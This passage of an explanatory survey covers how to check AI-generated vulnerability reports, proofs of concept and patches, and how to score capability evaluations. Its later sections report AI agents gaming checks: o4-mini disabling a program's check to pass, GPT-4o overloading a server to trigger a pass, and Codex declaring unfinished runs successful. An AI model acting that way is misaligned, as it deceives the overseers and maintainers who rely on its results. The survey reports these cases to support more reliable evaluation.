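1. Is there a signal? The script has to finish normally and leave a sign of trouble in its log, such as a crash message, a sanitizer report or its own announcement of success.
2. Does the signal match the flaw? Chen wrote down the expected behaviour for all 102 cases, using descriptions from a public vulnerability database, before running any of them.
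3. Does the signal disappear on harmless input?
4. Does the signal disappear on the fixed version?

An attempt counts as strictly confirmed if it matches the flaw and passes both controls. If it matches the flaw but passes only the negative control, it goes into a weaker category. Chen treats anything less as incomplete evidence.

The paper's names for the controls are backwards. It calls a signal "input-independent" if it is absent on harmless input, and "version-independent" if it is absent on the fixed version. But a signal that disappears when the input or version changes depends on what was changed.

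One confirmed case, a cross-site scripting flaw in the Beego web framework (CVE-2025-30223), shows what a good result looks like. Version 2.3.5 copies an attacker's text into the page unchanged, while version 2.3.6 encodes it so that the browser displays it as text instead of running it. The proof of concept gave a signal on 2.3.5 but not on 2.3.6, and gave none with harmless input.

### Repairing the surroundings but not the test

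Old test code often fails for mundane reasons, such as a dead download link. Fixing these problems also changes the test, so Chen separates two kinds of run. The first uses the code untouched. If it cannot finish, Chen may repair the environment for a second run, but may not change the proof of concept, the success check or the description of expected behavior. If the auditor rewrote the attack and it then worked, that would be little evidence that the original worked.

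In a pilot on 20 of the cases, three gave a signal only after such a repair. Each repair changed one to three lines, for example to fetch a retired operating system's packages from an archive.

Chen also tried to run the published code of 18 papers on AI and software vulnerabilities. These came from a selection of 104 papers, of which 59 had publicly available code. Ten of the 18 systems did their intended work without changes, one did so after a repair, and seven failed with or without repairs. Installing missing components took a median of 42 seconds, but several of the failed systems also needed outside services or data.

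The set of 102 had another problem that this kind of repair would not fix. In 58 cases, the script contained the identifier of a different vulnerability from the one on its folder. Some of these scripts were not just mislabelled but tested the wrong flaw. For example, a folder for one flaw in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, held a test for another TensorFlow flaw, so even a perfect result would be evidence for the wrong vulnerability.

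### What survived the controls

The main part of the audit had 87 runs, covering the 82 cases outside the pilot and five repeats. Thirty-four runs gave a signal, and 23 of those signals matched the described flaw. One of the other 11 came from a script that always reported success without checking whether anything had happened.

Chen got a verdict from the patched control in 30 cases, and the signal persisted on the fixed version in 20 of them. Four of those 20 came from the pilot and are not among the 34 signals, so the main runs had 16 out of 26. Chen tried the negative control on 19 signals, but two of the flaws had no meaningful harmless input and one program would not build. In the 16 usable tests, seven signals still appeared on harmless input.

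Chen's case-by-case results show what became of all 34 signals:

| Outcome | Signals |
|---|---|
| Did not match the described flaw | 11 |
| Matched, but persisted in at least one control | 14 |
| Matched and failed no control, but a control was missing or impossible | 7 |
| Matched and passed both controls | 2 |

Two cases met every condition. Seven of the other 32 are undecided, so it would be wrong to call all 32 artifacts.

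The count of 20 persistent signals is probably also too high. Chen had to create each fixed version, usually by swapping in a newer release of a language, library or system package. For some old operating systems, the package source had no fix, so the supposedly fixed version was still vulnerable. A signal that persists there is not evidence against the proof of concept, but Chen includes these cases in the 20 without saying how many there are. In two other cases, the "vulnerable" version of the Go language already contained the fix and the proofs of concept still reported success, which is strong evidence against them.

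Passing the patched control is not conclusive either. Ten signals disappeared on the fixed version, but five of those did not match the described flaw. A new release often fixes several flaws at once, so a test for one flaw can stop producing a signal because the update removed another. Two more of the ten appeared on harmless input, so the success check was distinguishing the two versions without depending on anything hostile in the input, as a script that read the version number would.

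### A false alarm in OpenSSL and a possible miss in Log4j

CVE-2020-1967 is a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. When two programs set up an encrypted connection, they send each other a list of the kinds of digital signature they accept. An attacker can crash the program at the other end by sending a malformed list.

The AI-written test called the OpenSSL function `SSL_check_chain` with a null pointer, which doesn't point to any valid memory. The function crashed when it tried to use the pointer. The test never sent a message, and a comment in its code read "simulate vulnerability".

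The test initially did well on Chen's scale. It ran without modification, crashed cleanly, and matched the expected behaviour, since the real flaw also causes a crash. Chen then ran it on OpenSSL 1.1.1g, which contains the official fix, and it still crashed. The test had broken the function's preconditions, as the LibRaw harness did. The fix changed how OpenSSL handles the malformed message and did not need to change what happens when a caller breaks those preconditions.

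Other tests went wrong in similar ways. A test for another OpenSSL flaw manually set a pointer to null. A test for a flaw in the Rust language included code that deliberately stopped the program with an error. The success check counted that error as the vulnerability, so it reported success on both the vulnerable and the fixed release.

Success checks can also miss attacks that work. Log4Shell (CVE-2021-44228) was a flaw in Log4j that let an attacker run code on a server by getting it to log a certain piece of text. The script for this case looked for a marker file that the attack was supposed to create. The file never appeared, so the script reported failure, although Chen judged that the attack had run.

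As evidence for that judgment, Chen quotes a completed web request and the reply "Hello, world!". An ordinary application could send that reply to any visitor, so a negative control would have been useful here too. Across the 20 pilot cases, Chen counted two success checks that raised false alarms and three that missed a real signal.

### Scoring the built-in success checks

Many of the scripts print a success message when the attack appears to have worked. Chen compared these messages with the results of the patched control in the 30 cases that had a verdict, counting a signal as genuine if it disappeared on the fixed version.

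| | Signal disappeared on the fixed version | Signal persisted |
|---|---|---|
| Script announced success | 6 | 11 |
| Script did not announce success | 4 | 9 |

Sensitivity is the share of genuine signals that the scripts announced, and specificity is the share of the others that they left unannounced:

sensitivity = 6 / (6 + 4) = 60%

specificity = 9 / (9 + 11) = 45%

A reviewer who sees an announcement will mostly want to know how likely it is to be right:

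correct announcements = 6 / (6 + 11) ≈ 35%

That is hardly better than ignoring the announcements, because 10 of the 30 signals (33 percent) were genuine overall. Among the 13 cases with no announcement, four (31 percent) were genuine. In this sample, the scripts' verdicts gave almost no information about which signals were genuine.

However, the sample is small, and the 95 percent confidence intervals run from 31 to 83 percent for sensitivity and from 26 to 66 percent for specificity. The patched control is also an imperfect standard, since some supposedly fixed versions still had the flaw and some of the signals that disappeared came from a different flaw from the one being tested.

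Chen worked alone, and all the case-level results come from one benchmark. The system that produced the benchmark never checked most of its successes against a description of the flaw, and the results may reflect that system's particular behavior. Chen registered a statistical plan in advance, but the plan requires cases from many papers, and the benchmark's paper is the only one of the 42 in the pool that has gone through the full case-level audit. Chen therefore labels the results exploratory. They are good evidence that a success message can be badly wrong, but much weaker evidence of how often that happens elsewhere.

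### When nobody has fixed the flaw yet

Chen could use official fixes because the vulnerabilities were old. An agent looking for new flaws has no fixed version to compare with.

The negative control is still available, but it would not necessarily have caught the OpenSSL mistake. If a reviewer had replaced the empty pointer with a proper connection, the crash would presumably have disappeared, just as it would for a real flaw. The control shows that the crash depends on what the test supplies, but not that an attacker could supply the same input, so the replay outside the harness is still important.

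A reviewer could also write a trial fix, or have an agent write one, to use as the fixed version. This works only if the fix is correct. In the OpenSSL test, an agent that sees the crash might make `SSL_check_chain` reject empty pointers. The test would then crash the original but not the patched version, so it would pass the patched control even though the trial fix removed only the artifact and left the real vulnerability in place.

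Almost any crash will disappear if someone puts a check in front of it. For *RootSink* (2026), a collection of reproducible crashes in C and C++ programs, researchers applied the separate blocks of each developer fix one at a time. They found 1,273 crashes that a single block could stop. In their leading example, the fix has eight blocks, and one of them stops the crash by itself. The other blocks in such a fix may be essential or may be unrelated tidying, and testers can't tell which just from seeing the crash disappear.

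A bad trial fix can also lead a reviewer to dismiss a real flaw. If the flaw can be triggered in two ways and the fix blocks only one, a proof of concept that uses the other will still work, and the reviewer may take this as evidence that the finding is an artifact.

### Patches that only stop the crash

There is now a good deal of evidence on how often AI-written fixes have these problems. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in mruby, a compact version of the programming language Ruby. Its compiler translates a program into simple instructions, which a virtual machine carries out. If a call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into an array, but in one kind of assignment it miscounted and left 15 arguments unpacked. The virtual machine then treated an ordinary value as the address of an array and read invalid memory.

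The developers corrected the count in the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check to the virtual machine, at the point of the crash, that the value was an array. This stopped the reported crash, but a similar assignment elsewhere still read invalid memory. If the first unpacked argument happened to be an array, the check passed and the program silently continued with the wrong data. Running the original input on the patched version would have given the same result with either fix.

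Agents seem to favor patching the code where a program crashes. Shen and colleagues examined patches that OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote for an existing benchmark of 300 flaws. In 92 cases, the developers had fixed the flaw outside the functions listed in the crash trace. In 64 percent of those, the agent's patch changed a function in the trace and still passed the benchmark's test.

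The researchers built their own benchmark from 213 flaws of this kind. They fuzzed each program to find other inputs that triggered the same error, along with harmless inputs whose results a patch should not change. The strongest of 11 agents stopped the original crash in 97.2 percent of cases. Its success rate fell to 81.7 percent when the additional crashing inputs were included, so about one in six of its apparently successful patches failed on another input that triggered the same error. Only 59.2 percent of its patches passed every check. Across all the agents, testing with only the original crash inflated the success rate by an average factor of 1.83.

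These flaws are harder than most because the researchers chose ones whose cause lies away from the crash. But benchmarks of old flaws can overstate how well agents would do on new ones, which have no published fix to remember. On the 300-flaw benchmark, about a quarter of the patches from three leading agents closely resembled the developers' own, which suggests that the models had seen those fixes in training. To reduce this advantage, Shen and colleagues moved old flaws into newer versions of the programs and rewrote the surrounding code.

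Testing a trial fix on many related inputs depends in part on already having a correct fix, which reviewers may not have for a new flaw. Shen and colleagues used their own corrected version of each program to decide which crashing inputs belonged to the flaw in question. Without such a version, a reviewer whose patched program still crashes may be unable to tell whether the patch is incomplete or the crash has another cause.

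*P2Patch* (2026) describes a system that repairs vulnerabilities without using a reference fix. After a patch blocks the original proof of concept, an agent attacks the patched program, looking for another way to trigger the same vulnerability. Each confirmed bypass becomes a test that later patches must pass, and the process repeats for up to four rounds. A bypass may still exist even if the agent finds none.

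### How good a control needs to be

A patch that is unfit for release can still be useful as a control. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) gives an example from PHP, whose `range()` function builds a list of values between two endpoints. When given the number 9.9 and an empty array, the function wrongly treated both as text and crashed.

The developers' fix corrected the test that sorts numbers from text. A more defensive patch raised an error whenever one of the endpoints was not text. Both stopped the crash and passed PHP's existing tests. But PHP is supposed to accept a number with a numeral in quotation marks, such as 9.9 and '0', and the defensive patch rejected that combination, which would leave users with a broken function. A reviewer who only wanted to know whether the crash came from confusing text with other types might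 still have got the right answer with the defensive patch.

The group tested patches for 112 old bugs against the tests that the projects' developers had added with their own fixes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the crash in 90.2 percent of cases, but 32.7 percent of those patches failed the developers' tests. Some of the failing patches, like the defensive PHP patch, would still have been usable controls because they stop the fault and fail the tests for a different reason.

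Results from PVBench, a benchmark from a research group that includes Shi and Xing, support the same conclusion. Chen reports that more than 40 percent of the patches that passed PVBench's basic tests failed stricter ones. The two research groups share members, so their results are not fully independent.

A patch that simply disables a feature is a much worse control because it removes every signal that involves the feature, whether the signal came from a flaw or from the test set-up.

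### The dispute over 1Password's figures

The most widely reported numbers on AI-written fixes come from a company that makes a password manager. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) describes 6,480 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six recently disclosed vulnerabilities. After excluding 400 attempts in which a model appeared to look for the official fix, the company reported these results:

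| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability without harmful side effects | 26.0% |
| Fixed it but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left it unfixed, added a new vulnerability, or both | 53.9% |

More than a third of the patches in the top two rows were also fragile. For example, a vulnerability in the software library Spring AI let an attacker's text reach a component that evaluates expressions and could run harmful ones. The models often patched this by altering certain characters in the text to make it harmless. An attacker might still find a harmful expression that avoids those characters, so a proper fix would have replaced the component with a restricted one.

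*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tests models' patches for six deliberately difficult vulnerabilities. Each official fix had to involve several files, functions or code paths. The instructions to the models varied in quality, to imitate developers who misunderstand a bug. When the guidance about the cause or the fix was wrong, only 15 percent of patches were clean.

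Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, responded that the benchmark misrepresents AI patching. Wheeler summarises the objections in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation: some instructions specified the wrong fix, others did not allow the models to test their work, and 1Password used only the default reasoning settings. By the consultancy's count, 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86 percent) blocked the exploit that came with the task.

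The complaint about wrong instructions is a good reason not to quote 26 percent as a general success rate. But wrong instructions explain at most part of the result, because the share of clean fixes rose only to 31 percent when the models had carefully checked guidance. The ban on testing and the modest settings may also have lowered that number, and 1Password has since acknowledged that its constraints may have limited the tools.

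The consultancy's own review points out a different weakness in the 86 percent figure, which is that blocking one exploit is not a full repair. This matters to anyone using a trial fix as a control, because most of these patches would have made the signal disappear. 1Password's graders thought that only about 46 percent fixed the vulnerability without creating another security problem. The two figures cover different sets of patches, so the gap between them is only a rough guide.

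Both organisations also had something at stake. Trail of Bits works with OpenAI on a project to patch open-source software, and 1Password's paper had criticised two of that project's patches. Hussain (2026), a former Trail of Bits employee writing independently, added in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* that 1Password's paper contained arithmetic errors and overlooked earlier research.

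The two models being tested also graded the patches, which is a further weakness. flyingpenguin's polemical blog post *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* quotes a later part of the paper as reporting that the automatic grades agreed with the researchers' own reviews only 65.9 percent of the time. Errors that frequent could skew the results in either direction.

AI-written fixes have been improving quickly. In Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, an agent from 2025 correctly fixed 33 of 63 vulnerabilities from a US government contest, while the best agents of early 2026 fixed about 45. More capable models have come out since all these studies, so the best current agents probably fail less often than the studies found.

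### Official fixes can be wrong too

An official fix is usually a better control than a trial fix, but it can still be wrong. *SoK* (2025), a survey of automatic repair, cites research that found about 12 percent of security patches defective. Seven percent did not fully fix the vulnerability, and 5 percent introduced a new one. When Shen and colleagues inspected developers' fixes for their benchmark, they discarded some that did not address the cause of the flaw and removed unrelated changes from others.

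One of 1Password's six cases, a Linux kernel vulnerability known as Copy Fail, shows how such an error can spread. According to figures that flyingpenguin quotes, the official fix contained a small counting error, which the kernel's maintainers corrected in their next change. 1Password had given its graders the uncorrected version as the standard. Of 783 AI-written patches for Copy Fail, 248 contained the same error, and the graders noticed it in 24.

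## Deciding whether a real bug is a vulnerability, and what to report

A project's developers may decide that a crash is not a vulnerability even if it reproduces on the original program, starts from a public function and disappears once someone fixes the code. A library and the programs that call it share responsibility for handling data safely. If a crash happens only because the calling program didn't meet its responsibility, the crash doesn't violate any of the library's guarantees.

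FlatBuffers, the library for storing structured data mentioned earlier, divides this work unusually clearly, and its developers have ruled on crashes on both sides of that division.

### Three crashes in FlatBuffers

FlatBuffers lets a program read stored data directly from memory without unpacking it first. The data contains offsets, which give the distance ahead to the next item. The functions that read the data follow these offsets without checking that they stay inside the buffer, which saves time for a program that reads only its own files. According to the documentation, callers should first check data from anywhere else with a separate routine called the Verifier.

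Suppose a harness skips the Verifier and passes random bytes to `GetRoot`, the function that uses the first offset to find the start of the data. The offset will probably point outside the buffer, and the program will crash when it tries to read a field. This is the kind of crash that FalseCrashReducer rejected. An application that skipped the Verifier on data from the internet would have a vulnerability, but the application's developers would be responsible for fixing it.

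In spring 2026, the Texas A&M team reported a crash in FlexBuffers, a related format that the library also supports. The team's test had run the Verifier, which accepted the buffer, but a function that converts stored values to text then read past the end of a four-byte block of memory. FuzzingBrain's *Three Gates Before We File* describes the case, which is issue 9008 in the project's public tracker.

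A FlatBuffers maintainer confirmed the bug within days and proposed a fix titled "Reject unterminated FlexBuffers keys during verification". A key is text that should end with a zero byte, which marks where a function reading the key should stop. Judging by its title, the fix changed the Verifier rather than the function that crashed. That fits the project's design, in which the reading functions may treat any data that the Verifier has passed as valid.

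Less than two weeks later, the team filed issue 9040, which involved a schema, a description of the fields in a piece of data and their types. Developers usually build the schema into their program, but FlatBuffers can also load one from a file while the program is running, a feature called reflection. The team found that `VerifyObject`, which checks data against a schema loaded this way, could run past the end of a block of memory.

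Two days later, a commenter on the issue pointed to a similar overflow, issue 8567. The project had already ruled that one "no vulnerability" because users are responsible for making sure that the data comes from a trusted source. The commenter added that the project had fixed the earlier bug anyway.

FlatBuffers' developers did not think issue 8567 broke a security promise, but they did think the code was worth correcting. A reviewer who takes "not a vulnerability" to mean "not a bug" would miss the second judgment.

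### Written rules for each library

After its checks on the harness and the two reproductions, FuzzingBrain compares each crash with a file of security rules for the library in question. The file records which inputs the developers trust, which functions an attacker might reach, and what kinds of crash the project has refused to treat as vulnerabilities. The one for FlatBuffers covers all three of the cases above:

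| Situation | The team's rule |
|---|---|
| The program reads data without running the Verifier | The caller is responsible, so drop the crash |
| The data passes the Verifier and then causes a crash | The Verifier is incomplete, so report the crash |
| The crash depends on a hostile schema | The project assumes that it controls the schema, so drop the crash |

The team adds a rule only if it can cite something the project itself has published, such as its security policy, a comment in its public code or a maintainer's statement in the issue tracker. This requirement is meant to stop the team from gradually adding rules that dismiss real bugs.

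When a crash in FlatBuffers comes from a harness that never ran the Verifier, the team adds the missing call, tries again, and reports the crash only if it still occurs. Several candidate crashes turned out to need verification first.

The rules would also have prevented one of the team's three rejected Chromium reports. V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, can start quickly by loading a snapshot, a saved copy of its memory in a ready-to-run state. FuzzingBrain found that loading a malformed snapshot could make V8 use memory it had already released. The harness was sound, and the crash also occurred outside it. But V8's policy excludes "vulnerabilities that rely on an attacker-controlled snapshot blob", and the developers declined to fix the bug. The team had not written any rules for V8 at that point.

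A snapshot normally comes with the program that uses V8, so supplying a hostile one is close to altering the target. A tester who patches Firefox's content process also starts with control over part of the program, but Mozilla's threat model assumes an attacker can gain that control. V8's threat model does not assume that an attacker can replace the snapshot.

Dawn, the part of Chrome that gives web pages access to the graphics processor, has a similar exclusion. It keeps a cache on disk and checks the files for accidental damage but not deliberate tampering. The team expects Dawn's developers to reject any crash that requires editing the cache, because an attacker who can write to those files has easier ways to take over the computer. According to FuzzingBrain, the XML library libxml2 goes further and treats all XML input as trusted, so the program calling it is responsible for guarding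 against a hostile document that makes it run out of memory.

### What the rules can miss

The FlatBuffers schema bugs suggest that FuzzingBrain's checks discard more than noise, although FuzzingBrain argues that they don't. Every crash that matches an exclusion has to be dropped, so if the team found another bug like issue 8567 today, it would not report it, even though the project thought that one was worth fixing. The team logs every crash it drops, with the rule and the line of documentation behind the decision. A maintainer could ask to see the log, but would first have to suspect that the team had dropped a relevant crash.

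A cited document can also be open to interpretation. According to the reply to issue 9040, users are responsible for supplying trusted data. Taken literally, that would also excuse the crash in issue 9008, which started with malformed data. FuzzingBrain interprets the reply as applying to schemas, which makes sense because the project accepted issue 9008, but the reply does not distinguish schemas from other data.

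The team also admits that writing the rules by hand is slow, and that when software extracts them from a project's documents, a person still has to check that each one is correct and cites the right line. Another admitted weakness is that the rules go out of date. A project may add a new sandbox or start trusting a new kind of input, and nothing alerts the team that its file no longer matches.

Many projects publish no threat model. For those, FuzzingBrain reports only clear-cut memory errors, and acknowledges that this probably misses other bugs the maintainers would want to fix. The greatest risk it describes is that maintainers who have seen too many poor AI reports will start closing all automated reports unread, including the good ones.

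### How much work the reports create

Maintainers now have to make these judgements far more often. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) estimates that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week. Some projects now get hundreds at once, often from people who can't answer questions about what they sent.

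*Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026) puts the time needed to review one report at one to eight hours. At that rate, 200 reports would take one person 5 to 40 working weeks.

Curl's experience shows that better reports have not necessarily made this easier. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has shown an early AI report that invented both the faulty function and the debugging session. The project stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026 and left HackerOne, a platform for handling them. Stenberg hoped that ending the payments would remove the incentive to send junk, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. The project returned to HackerOne a month later.

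By October, Stenberg (2026) was writing in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that few of the reports were still worthless, but there were a great many of them, and different people running the same tools often found the same bug. Stenberg thinks AI is very good at finding bugs but "still weak at understanding security context". That matches the review of 45 AI-reported findings described earlier, most of which were ordinary bugs.

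A good report takes curl's developers longer to assess than a bad one. They can quickly dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist, but if the bug is real, they have to understand it and work out whether it breaks a security promise, which takes hours or even days. Stenberg sees no rise in ordinary bug reports or proposed code changes comparable to the increase in vulnerability reports, which suggests that people are sending ordinary bugs through the security channel.

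Stenberg's talk includes an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take 1,780 hours, which the company priced at $128,000. That is about 400 times the cost of the scan, excluding any fixes. Contrast Security sells products for this kind of problem, but that does not affect the arithmetic.

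Some projects have coped by taking breaks from security work. Gascón (2026) reports in *Newsletter #017* that the OpenJS Foundation, which publishes vulnerability records for many JavaScript projects, took one from 17 September to 6 October, following curl's example. Volunteers watched for emergencies, and there were none. Despite the break, the foundation published 34 records in September, more than in any previous month.

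Maintainers disagree about which part of the work is holding them up. Valsorda (2026), who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that it is assessing which potential flaws are real. Valsorda points out that maintainers can run the same AI models as everyone else, so an unchecked report from a stranger is worth about as much as their own model's output. Strangers also cannot do much to help with the checking unless the maintainers already trust them.

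Similarly, Stenberg finds that curl's developers can usually fix a bug quickly once they have confirmed it. But a maintainer of Netty, a library for writing network software, said the main difficulty was no longer finding flaws but fixing them in the limited time available. These views may simply reflect different projects. The difference affects what to ask of a reporter, because a proposed fix helps Netty more than it helps a project still working out whether the bug is a vulnerability.

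### From thousands of findings to 99 reports

The Netty maintainer was taking part in a trial in which GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, checked findings before sending any reports. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that the trial, Codename MDASH, turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 private reports for six projects. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud*, describes MDASH as a tool that uses teams of AI agents to find flaws and test whether attackers could exploit them.

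The Taiwanese news report 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. Microsoft's MAI Cyber model scanned the code.
2. GitHub Security Lab, the company's security research group, removed duplicates.
3. Seven Microsoft researchers checked by hand that each remaining problem was real, and worked out a specific fix.
4. The maintainers received a private report with the suggested fix.

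A researcher also reviews every report from GitHub Security Lab's own AI audits, according to *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (Zorz, 2026).

The six projects were AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. By 15 November 2026, their maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws, and 14 of the fixes had shipped in an official release. An ImageMagick maintainer said that just reading and understanding a security report normally took 30 minutes to an hour, and that the checked reports were much quicker to deal with.

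This is a good result, but it does not give a false-positive rate, because maintainers may have rejected some of the other 44 reports or may not have reviewed them yet. The reduction from thousands to 99 is also hard to interpret, because it removed duplicates as well as mistakes. The 55 fixes do not prove that there were 55 vulnerabilities, since projects also fix bugs they do not consider security problems, as FlatBuffers did.

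The manual checks took about two days per project, or 12 days in all. That is roughly an hour per report if one researcher worked on each project, or nearly seven hours if all seven worked on every project. Both figures fall within the one to eight hours that Aniszczyk and colleagues estimate for a maintainer, so the trial may have moved much of the work to Microsoft instead of eliminating it.

For volunteers, that is still a large benefit. But it requires a company willing to pay for the researchers. Microsoft also announced a new version of its security model alongside the results. The projects had all received support from a GitHub fund for securing open-source software, so their maintainers already had a relationship with the people sending the reports. Valsorda allows an exception for such relationships.

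### What a report should contain

Published guidance generally assumes that the reporter has no such relationship and must earn the maintainers' confidence through the report. Aniszczyk and colleagues, writing for OpenSSF and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, ask researchers to privately send a proof of concept, a proposed patch, and test cases that would reveal the bug if it came back. They also ask researchers to be open about whether and how they used AI.

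They advise projects to publish their own requirements and a threat model. The threat model should mention configurations the project forbids or does not care about, because AI tools often report an "amazing" flaw that requires full administrator rights or a setup that users are told to avoid. A written policy does not stop such reports, but maintainers can cite it when they decline one.

In *The Vulnerability Report Is Dead. Long Live the Prompt!*, the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, puts more weight on how the AI reached its conclusion. It treats the finished report as little more than the model's summary, which may leave out failed attempts and present guesses as facts. The foundation wants to see the instructions the model received.

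The table compares these requests with what FuzzingBrain sends to maintainers.

| | Evidence | Fix | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aniszczyk and colleagues | Private proof of concept | Proposed patch and test cases | Whether and how the reporter used it |
| Eclipse Foundation | Reproduction steps, the exact version examined, and whether anyone verified the finding independently of the model | No request | Prompt, model, context supplied, tools allowed, and number of attempts |
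| FuzzingBrain | Scripts to build and run the test, the short program that reproduces the crash, a script that generates the input, and the AddressSanitizer log | Proposed patch | Not part of the package |

Sources disagree most about patches. Aniszczyk and colleagues say that fixes matter more than findings, and that even a patch the maintainers don't use can save them hours by showing where the problem is. But Wheeler, one of Aniszczyk's co-authors, also cites 1Password's argument that judging a patch for a complex vulnerability can take at least as much understanding as writing a correct one. If so, an unreliable patch may add to the maintainers' work. OpenSSF (2026), introducing its October guide to finding and fixing vulnerabilities with AI, tells developers to require automated tests and human review before accepting an AI patch.

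The October guide also recommends looking for possible vulnerabilities in one step and confirming them in a separate step, because an AI agent that tries to do both at once often dismisses real vulnerabilities. It further recommends running the AI several times, since each run can find different things. This is a problem for the Eclipse Foundation's idea that the prompt is the new reproduction step, because a maintainer who runs the same prompt may get a different answer. The prompt helps show where a finding came from, but a test that crashes every time is better evidence that the bug exists.

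### Changes that nobody asks about

The Eclipse Foundation's list does not include a record of the changes the agent made to the target. The version number identifies the code the agent started with, which may not be the code that crashed. The list of tools shows whether the agent could edit files, but not whether it did. The web-testing agent that planted a vulnerability in an application could have supplied an accurate prompt, model name and version number without revealing the file it had added.

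The headings in Aniszczyk and colleagues' advice to researchers also do not mention such changes, nor do the six main points that OpenSSF picks out from the October guide. Disclosing the use of AI would not necessarily reveal them, because a reporter could say exactly which model found a flaw without knowing that the model had switched off a check along the way.

FlatBuffers shows why the omission could matter. According to FuzzingBrain's record of issue 9008, the proof of concept called the Verifier, which made the crash the library's responsibility. If an agent had edited the Verifier to accept everything, the agent's proof of concept would also call the Verifier, pass its check and crash. The two reports would look much the same, but the second crash would be an artifact of the edit.

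Some of the other requests would also help expose an edit like this, though that is not their main purpose. A maintainer who adds the reporter's test case to the project's own tests will run it on the project's own code, where the Verifier is intact. FuzzingBrain's package lets the maintainer rebuild the test without anything from the team's repository, so any change that the crash depends on would have to be in the package. In both cases, though, the maintainer has to run the test, and in the second they also have to notice any change in the package.

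Mozilla's practice comes closer to explicit disclosure. The 2023 colour-picker report included its patch. In the verdict on the IndexedDB bug, the verifier stated that the finding needed no patches or changed preferences, but did not mention the special testing functions.

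## Scoring capability evaluations when the agent can edit the environment

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, often by having it exploit a flaw that the evaluators already know about. The reviewer has to judge whether a success shows the ability the test was meant to measure, not whether the flaw exists. A model can pass a hacking test without breaking into the target. In a test by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a model came across the answer in a settings file.

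Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, describe a sound test as a chain of two equivalences:

the agent has the ability ⇔ the agent completes the task ⇔ the success check reports a pass

They call the first link task validity and the second outcome validity. Each link must hold in both directions, so a test is also unsound if a capable agent fails because a website it needs has changed.

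A high score can mislead for any of these reasons:

- The agent altered the target. CAISI found that OpenAI's o4-mini, asked to fix a bug that made an internal check in a program fail, simply disabled the check and passed.
- The agent altered the success check, or satisfied it without doing the task. In another CAISI test, GPT-4o had to exploit a flaw that sends a server into an endless loop. It overloaded the server with data instead, and the success check recorded a pass because the server had stopped responding.
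- The evaluators made the target easier to attack than the real system. The agent may have done exactly what they asked, but the score does not describe the system that people use.

### Keeping the success check away from the agent

CAISI uses its own version of CVE-Bench, a set of tasks in which agents exploit known flaws in web applications. CAISI gives the agents a copy of the target's source code to study, and at least seven models edited their copy to make it easier to attack. None of them benefited, because the success check applied to a separate server that the edits did not affect.

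In *AgentXploit*, Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) applied the same separation throughout their benchmark, AgentXploit-Bench, which contains 72 known vulnerabilities from 12 open-source projects for building or running AI agents. Each task runs one exact version of the vulnerable program in an isolated environment, apart from the attacker. Before adding a task, the researchers ran a known exploit to confirm that the flaw was present and that the success check could detect it.

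They also built AgentXploit, a system in which one agent studies the source code and another attacks the running program. The table shows what each agent may do.

| | Code-reading agent | Attacking agent | Success check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the source code | Yes | Yes | No |
| Send input to the target | No | Yes | No |
| Read the target's protected data | No | No | If necessary |
| Decide whether the attack worked | No | No | Yes |

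The attacking agent must use a route open to a real attacker, such as an uploaded file. The success check then tests for a specific kind of harm, such as a changed database or a request to an outside server. The attack must also match a path that the code-reading agent reported, so the system cannot earn credit by finding one flaw and exploiting an easier one.

Liang and colleagues' results for OpenAI's Codex show how much an independent check matters. In 216 runs, the check confirmed 83 successes (38 percent). In 92 of the other runs, Codex declared that it had finished although it had not succeeded. An evaluator who counted those runs as successes as well would have reported a score of 81 percent. Chen's audit found a similar problem with scripts that announced their own success.

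The drawback of this separation is that each success check detects only one outcome. AgentXploit found eight other vulnerabilities in the same projects, but they did not count toward its score. Its score of 59 percent therefore measures how often it found and exploited the chosen flaws, not how many flaws it can find.

### Scoring against the fixed version

A benchmark can also use the patched control as its scoring rule. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, did this for 1,507 old vulnerabilities in 188 projects. The agent receives the vulnerable source code and a short description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. The evaluators run that input on two versions of the program, both built with sanitizers. It passes if:

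the vulnerable version crashes and the fixed version does not

An agent gains nothing by editing its copy of the source code, because the evaluators run only the input, on their own builds.

The rule depends on having a good fixed version. Chen often had to use a whole new release, but Wang and colleagues searched the project's history for the individual change that stopped a known input from causing a crash. They also removed cases where the developers' note described more than one fix. A crash that disappears in the fixed version is therefore much more likely to involve the intended flaw, although the rule does not require the crash to match the description.

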